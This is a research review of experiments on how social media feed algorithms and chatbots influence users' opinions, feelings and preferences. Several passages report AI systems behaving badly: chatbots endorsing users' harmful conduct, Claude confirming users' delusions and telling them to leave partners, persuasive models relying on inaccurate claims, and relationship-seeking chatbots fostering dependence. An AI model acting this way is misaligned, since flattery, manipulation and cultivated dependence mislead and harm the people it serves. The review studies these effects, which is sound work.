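During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The three-month experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users switched to the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards supporters of the other party) did not detectably change.

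The algorithm increased engagement, but removing it didn't change people's politics. That fits a system that gains engagement by choosing posts people respond to. The experiment can't rule out earlier influence, though, because participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment. Companion experiments showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess.

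Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, got more control by building their own video site, which looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In the three main experiments, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A balanced algorithm offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. People with strong views started with a video they agreed with, and moderates started on a randomly chosen side.

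Liu and colleagues recruited 7,851 people for these experiments and kept 6,044 after excluding repeat participants and people who did not engage with the site. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no effect of the slanted algorithm. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the algorithm made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

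The slanted algorithm had a much clearer effect on what people watched. Conservatives who used it chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos, and liberals chose 6 points more. But someone who picked at random would have watched about 12 points more from the starting side, because the site offered more of it. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence of a change in taste.

The slanted algorithm also changed moderates' viewing time in two cases. It added 7.3 minutes for those who started with a liberal video in the third experiment, and cut 4.9 minutes for those who started with a conservative video in the first. These effects are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the moderates in their sample leaned somewhat liberal, so a run of conservative videos put them off. The moderates whose opinions shifted were in neither of these groups,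 so where the slant increased viewing, it did not detectably change anyone's opinions.

A fourth experiment, with 1,032 participants, tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders radicalise people with ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues also analysed real YouTube recommendations and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate.

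These results count against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about personalised recommendations, because Liu and colleagues used recommendations that did not depend on viewing history. Both topics were also prominent issues, and opinions on those may be harder to change than opinions on obscure ones.

### Rankings on X that changed opinions

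*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, run without the company's help. *Science* published a later version in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

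The experiment ran in summer 2024, during the US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one trial, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

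Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects came from two separate trials and went in opposite directions, as predicted. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. Extra hostile posts also made people about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale in surveys shown in the feed, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

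So a week of different ranking can change how people feel about their opponents. But the researchers designed this ranking, and X's own system had not learned it. They also found no statistically significant effect on engagement. Participants shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, compared with 0.52 per cent among controls, and those shown fewer reshared 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent among controls. The experiment was too small to rule out a doubling of reshares, which would interest any social media company, although Piccardi and colleagues infer that any real effect on engagement would be small. Even a clear increase wouldn't settle the second question, because people might reshare an angry post without their feelings having changed.

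An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that this experiment helps reconcile the mixed results of earlier ones. Changing how much content people see from each political side often does little, whereas targeting hostile content has a measurable effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm that X used on its platform. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

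The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in the sample differ from one another.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
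| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2 per cent called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift appears to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

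A simple explanation is that the algorithm showed people more conservative content. The researchers recorded what each participant would see on both feeds. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more common on the algorithmic feed, posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

### Did the effects on X persist?

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that first exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects. They infer this from two findings. People who had already been using the algorithm did not change their opinions when they left it, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If the people who switched it on had gone back to their chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The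 lasting effect was not observed directly, because no participant switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back.

This may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only switched the algorithm off. If an algorithm influences people mainly when they first use it, removing it years later may have no detectable effect. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed on X were older, better educated and more interested in news than the majority, and they had rejected the default setting. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for measured traits such as age and education. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain it.

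It is also unclear whether X's algorithm has a lasting effect on users' convictions or only on which accounts they follow. Someone whose opinions stay the same after she stops using the algorithm may still be reading the activists she followed while using it. Clearing her list of followed accounts and asking for her opinions again a few months later would help to distinguish the two explanations.

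Engagement and conservative opinions rose in the same people, but one didn't necessarily cause the other. Posts on the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed, so people may have used X more simply because the posts were more popular. The conservative tilt also may not have come from optimising engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend on its owner's preferences, although an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

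### Engagement and what people say they want

So far, engagement has stood in for a person's evaluation of what she sees. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well it does so in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown her and the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. They showed her the tweets in random order and asked, among other things, whether she wanted to see tweets like each one.

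Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. The tweets it selected were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

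This suggests another way to raise the score, which the job example leaves out. A user may linger over an infuriating tweet without wanting another one, so the system gains engagement without either satisfying her preferences or changing them. A gap between clicks and stated wishes is therefore not evidence that a recommender has shifted anyone's preferences. Milli and colleagues surveyed users at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether years of using Twitter had shaped the stated wishes too.

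The study also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. It also contained fewer hostile tweets, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made users feel about either party. Ranking by what people ask for would probably make them more satisfied, but it may expose them to even more content that confirms what they already think.

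Milli and colleagues could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with millions of posts could perhaps find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. In a further test, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

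### When a change in people raises the score

To answer the second question, researchers need to separate the effect of changed users from the effect of better content. One way is to give two groups different feeds for a while and then show both groups the same content, x. If the first feed left people in state θ₁ and the second left them in state θ₂, the remaining difference in engagement is

u(x, θ₁) − u(x, θ₂).

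The content is now identical, so any difference must come from what the earlier feeds did to the people.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google, describes experiments of this kind on the company's search advertisements. The researchers showed groups of users different advertisements, then showed everyone the same ones. People who had seen poor advertisements had become less likely to click, which the researchers call *ads blindness*. People who had seen relevant advertisements that led to good pages had become more likely to click, or *sighted*.

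This is clear evidence that a deployed system changed people in a way that affected its operator's returns. In response, Google gave more weight to quality when it auctioned advertising space, and it halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches. The researchers estimated that doing so would not reduce revenue in the long run, because users would become more willing to click.

In this case the incentive to change people led to fewer and better advertisements, as a longer horizon did in the clickbait example. The experience probably changed people's beliefs about whether Google's advertisements were worth a click, and those beliefs were accurate. Employees, rather than the advertising system, found the strategy by measuring how users changed, and they then altered the system to account for it. The same method would work just as well for a change that users would regret, if it brought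 in revenue.

Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues examined a more direct influence on preferences in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In laboratory experiments, they showed people a manipulated rating for a television programme and presented it as a recommender's prediction of the rating each person would give. After watching the programme, people tended to give ratings closer to the number they had seen. The effect was weaker when people had reason to doubt the system's reliability. In a further experiment, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the distortion.

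That proportionality makes it possible to work out which objectives would reward the influence. Let L be the rating she would have given without seeing a prediction, D the prediction on display, and k the fraction of the distance she moves towards it. Her reported rating is

R = L + k(D − L).

Suppose she would have given a programme 3 stars (L), the site displays 4 (D), and k is 0.3 (an invented figure). She then reports 3.3. If developers score the recommender by its accuracy, its error falls from 1 star to 0.7, so displaying predictions makes the system look better than it is. But the error, (1 − k)(D − L), is still smallest when the site displays her true rating, so the recommender gains nothing by inflating the number. If developers instead score the recommender by how highly people rate what they watch, each extra star displayed adds 0.3 to the score. The recommender would then score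 highest by always displaying the maximum, at least until people stopped believing the displayed ratings.

Adomavicius and colleagues found a form of influence that some common objectives would reward, but they did not test whether a trained recommender would learn to exploit it. Ratings are also self-reported, so they don't show whether the viewer's enjoyment changed. She may have enjoyed the programme more because she expected to, or she may have enjoyed it no more than she otherwise would have and adjusted her rating to match an apparently expert opinion.

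### What short experiments can miss

Liu and colleagues' participants watched videos for less than half an hour, and even the Facebook and Instagram experiments lasted only three months. An experiment with a single session can't show whether small effects build up over many sessions. Suppose each session with a feed shifts a user by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, far too little for them to detect. If none of the change fades, 100 sessions will move her by 0.1, twice the largest effect of the slanted algorithm in their experiments. If a tenth of the accumulated change fades before each new session, the total will never exceed 0.01.

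Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a recommender moved 1 per cent of users by half the length of the scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would change by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group. This possibility is not far-fetched, because in the chatbot training experiments a model learned to single out the 2 per cent of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies.

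Other effects would also reach the control group. If ranking by engagement teaches politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people on a chronological feed will see those posts too. Comparing the two groups would miss this shared effect, however large it is. Milli and colleagues point out that the long-term effects of engagement ranking could therefore be greater than their results suggest.

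*Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of work by Gauthier and colleagues, suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

None of this is evidence that large hidden effects exist, because an experiment that could not have detected a slow effect barely changes the probability that there is one. Slow changes can also benefit people. Google's users learned to ignore poor advertisements, and readers may similarly learn to discount angry posts. Liu and colleagues describe one longer YouTube experiment, in which other researchers nudged more than 2,000 frequent users towards balanced news. It changed what people watched but not their attitudes.

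Experiments that took people off a platform entirely have found somewhat larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who leave Facebook also stop reading their friends' posts and spend the time on other things, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

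The most tested assumption behind Russell's hypothesis is that recommenders can move people towards extreme views, and the results are mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm shifted opinions on several issues in a conservative direction in seven weeks, but Democrats' views were largely unaffected and affective polarisation did not change. If the algorithm had been pushing each user towards the nearer extreme, Democrats should have moved left and affective polarisation should have risen. Piccardi and colleagues changed partisan hostility, but with a ranking designed for that purpose. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect from slanted videos and none from increasingly extreme ones.

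There is little direct evidence on whether extreme users are more predictable. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the liberals and conservatives with the strongest views chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random, so knowing someone's politics helped very little in predicting their next click. This may be partly because people often couldn't tell a video's leaning from its picture and title. A recommender with years of a person's history could predict much more.

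The feed experiments did not measure whether users became more predictable as their opinions shifted, or whether predictable users engaged more. The nearest evidence is from Adomavicius and colleagues, whose participants gave ratings closer to the predictions they had seen, but that study was not about politics. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured partisan and hostile tweets, but optimising for short-term engagement could explain that on its own.

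The experiments therefore support the claim that ranking can shift some political opinions and feelings within weeks, which is weaker than Russell's claim. His explanation of why recommenders would do this remains untested on real users. A platform could test it by giving separate groups of users recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they optimise, then showing both groups the same posts. If his explanation is right, users whose recommender optimised further ahead would hold more extreme views and would click on those posts more often and more predictably.

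## Controlled experiments on people who use chatbots

Almost anyone can run a chatbot and decide how it behaves, whereas few outside researchers can change how a platform ranks its posts. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in one trait, such as how readily it agrees with the user. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions about their views and intentions and rates the chatbot.

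The two sets of answers matter most in combination. If people give higher ratings to the version that changes them, a developer who trains on ratings, or just keeps the better-rated version, will end up with a chatbot that changes people. Testing whether they do requires measuring which version people prefer and estimating what they would have thought without the chatbot. Many experiments do only one.

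### An assistant with an opinion

In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant's suggestions favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

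People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Few people noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10 per cent of people when the assistant agreed with them and 30 per cent when it opposed them.

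The experiment shows that a system can shift people's stated views without debating them, but it gives no reason to think that users would reward a system for changing their views. People accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their opinion, so a developer who maximised accepted suggestions would probably get an assistant that agreed with each user rather than one that won users over to a single view. The comparison is rough because Jakesch and colleagues asked people for their original opinions only after the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

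### Chatbots that take the user's side

To study how agreement from AI affects users, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Human advisers endorsed the person's conduct in 39 per cent of 3,027 requests for advice, and the models' rate was higher by 48, apparently in percentage points. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum's voters had said they were. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. When given 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the conduct 47 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often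 than humans do, matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably in percentage points as well.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply. The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's real responses to the disputes, all of which sided with the poster. GPT-4o also rewrote each one in the same style to reach the opposite verdict, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it.

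The table shows how people who got the endorsing version differed from people who got the disapproving one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | +6% | +9% |
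| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, the first two effects were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Of the participants who received a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 per cent of those who received an endorsing one. In the second experiment, people who were told that the reply came from a human trusted it more, but it changed their judgment of the dispute no more than a reply labelled as AI did.

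The chatbot that left people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends also got better ratings. It is less clear which chatbot changed them, because everyone received either approval or disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Disapproval may have made people doubt themselves, while approval left them roughly where they would have been anyway. In that case, the better-rated chatbot had less influence.

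The experiments also don't show that people gave higher ratings *because* the chatbot had changed them. A man who was sure he was right before the conversation will enjoy hearing it confirmed. Whatever the reason for the higher ratings, a developer who picks the better-rated version also picks any influence it has on users. But the reason affects which remedy would work, because scoring the chatbot by the user's original preferences, u(x(a), θ₀), would not discourage flattery if the user already liked being flattered.

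Whether the endorsement harmed people depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the forum's voters had condemned the poster, so by that standard greater confidence was a mistake. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was to blame. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising did not help them.

### What people would have decided alone

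In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each completed 10 of 30 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked with an ordinary chatbot, talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or did not use a chatbot, before making their final choice.

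The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, giving on average 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked with it ended up with closer views than people who did not talk with a chatbot. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would grow. The most likely explanation is that even a one-sided adviser raises points that people had not considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people somewhat more accurate.

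The more sycophantic version pulled people together less, and its results were not detectably different from those with no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. On average, people again preferred the chatbot that moved them further from where they would have been, but here the movement looks like the result of decent advice. This case still fits the broad sense of an influence incentive.

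Other comparisons with a neutral or ordinary chatbot have also found less influence than Cheng and colleagues' experiments might suggest. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people in which a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This supports the suspicion that disapproval caused some of the difference in the earlier study, although blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of admitting fault. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues of four divisive political issues found that standard models did not affect attitudes, while explicitly sycophantic or contrary ones sometimes did.

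The studies also disagree about ratings. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave lower ratings to extra sycophancy. But the studies used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models they tested, so they measured the effect of going beyond the current level. People may like agreement up to roughly that level and dislike it above. They may also want more sympathy about a quarrel with a sister than about an investment.

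People can recognise heavy flattery when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, perhaps because people seeking advice on a quarrel aren't watching for flattery.

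### Wanting the chatbot itself

A chatbot could gain more directly by making people want to use it more. If its developer scores it by return visits, a user who comes to prefer the chatbot's company to her friends' raises that score by coming back more often.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested for such a change by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. People who used the sycophantic version said the conversations were more helpful and felt more understood. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of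 the neutral version.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Their friends may have been the same as before but rated lower in comparison with a chatbot that always seemed to understand them. If so, θ changed in a way that affects how people rate other parts of their lives. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure.

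In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, they found a direction v in the internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. While the model ran, they added λv to that activity, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot was cold and formal at λ = −1, while at λ = 1 it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and told users how much it cared about them.

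In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half discussed government policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
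| Engaging | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Lead shrank |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Lead grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked before and after |

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People grew more attached to them and more interested in AI companionship, while their enjoyment faded. Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a divergence between wanting and liking, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence.

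The split is less stark than that sounds. People still found the friendly versions more engaging at the end, by 4 points. Sadness at parting rose for every version, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour, by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44 per cent did, but the friendly versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

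Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals, and found that 23 per cent came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more. Random changes alone would produce a similar figure, since they would put about a quarter of people in each of the four combinations of rising or falling liking and wanting. In the randomised comparison, which is more informative, the relationship-seeking versions produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used them, or about 4 in 100.

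People rated a friendly chatbot 11 points more engaging than a cold one after one conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who wants people to enjoy a chatbot therefore has less incentive to make it friendly when judging it over a longer period. That incentive may well grow over time if the developer measures return visits instead, because attachment grew as enjoyment faded. The trial can't confirm this, since participants were paid to come back every day.

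Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked near λ = 0.5, and people liked the most intense version less, so a developer who maximised ratings would also have no reason to make a chatbot as clingy as possible. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28. The vector that made the chatbot friendlier also made it much more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effect of warmth from that of agreement.

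### Persuasion on instruction

The chatbots in all these experiments had a modest effect on people, but chatbots can have a much larger one when someone tells them to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had leading models and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in typed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

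The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of their claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

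In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. Donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because participants gave up real money, though the amounts were small.

The researchers told these models to persuade people and which strategy to use. The results therefore show how large an effect such models can have, but not whether a system trained to satisfy users would try to persuade them without being told to.

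### How long the changes last

Almost all the evidence on chatbots comes from answers people gave within minutes of a conversation or while still taking part in a study. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to repair a relationship but did not check whether they later did. Kirk and colleagues asked about future companionship on the last day of the trial. People can feel sure they were right just after a conversation, or want an AI companion at the end of a month of daily chats, without any lasting change in what they want.

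Short studies can also miss changes that need time to develop. In a parallel trial, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them a month later. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on these people's interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI systems are really conscious. Four weeks of daily use, however, raised that belief by 4.9 points.

The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. People who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 and could donate again, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what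 they gave. So most of the change from even a very persuasive conversation wears off within months. However, these people had talked with their persuader for a few minutes on each topic, and the researchers did not test the effect of having the same conversation every day.

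## Usage records and incidents from deployed chatbots

Some people talk to the same chatbot every day, often about their relationships, health or work. Companies keep records of these conversations, at least for a while. The records cover millions of people with real problems, using chatbots shaped by companies' actual training and commercial interests. News stories and other incident reports add detail about the worst cases. For example, a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy.

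Neither usage records nor incident reports have a comparison group. If a man grows more suspicious of his wife over 40 messages, the transcript can't show how suspicious he would have become if he had talked to a friend or to nobody. Usage records are therefore good evidence of how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way and how people rate it, but weaker evidence that the chatbot changed them.

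### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less authentically her own, or her actions less in line with her values.

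The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly rated the potential for these effects. A conversation has potential for distorted beliefs if the chatbot endorses dubious claims, for distorted value judgments if the user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, and for distorted actions if the user lets it make personal decisions or write personal messages. In the job example, misleading the woman about the market counts as distorting her beliefs. Talking her into contentment counts as distorting her value judgments only if her contentment isn't true to her values, which is the point in dispute.

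No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as most coding help, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the resulting rates in a post about the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
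| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user leaves moral judgment to the chatbot as a habit |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Potential was also more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Roughly 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

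Severe cases are so rare that small classification errors matter. The researchers compared 350 of Opus's ratings, from 50 conversations, with a person's. The ratings matched exactly in 74 per cent of cases and differed by two or more levels in 13. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to 1 in 100 of the conversations that passed the first filter, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.07 per cent across all conversations, close to the reported 0.076 per cent. Errors can also lower the rate. In a separate test, the filter removed about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

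### What happened in the affected conversations

Automated summaries of similar conversations give examples of what the ratings refer to. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Others asked Claude to judge their partners, and it called the partners toxic or narcissistic and told the users to leave. Others had Claude write their romantic messages, and it also told them to wait three or four hours before sending them.

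Anthropic stresses that these users took an active part. They asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and rarely objected to the answer. The simulated therapy conversations were similar, in that the user already wanted encouragement.

Conversations about dubious beliefs are the most likely to show real influence. In most of those with moderate or severe potential, the user built on each confirmation from the chatbot, and the beliefs grew more elaborate. Conversations about value judgments and actions mostly stayed at the same level. But a person developing a delusion may elaborate it whoever she talks to, so the escalation suggests influence without proving it.

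The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of their distorted beliefs. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return to the conversation and report it.

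The study found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. This category is the closest to a preference shift and also the hardest to detect, because someone whose values have changed will usually describe the new values as her own.

### Approval at the time and after acting

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than the average rated conversation.

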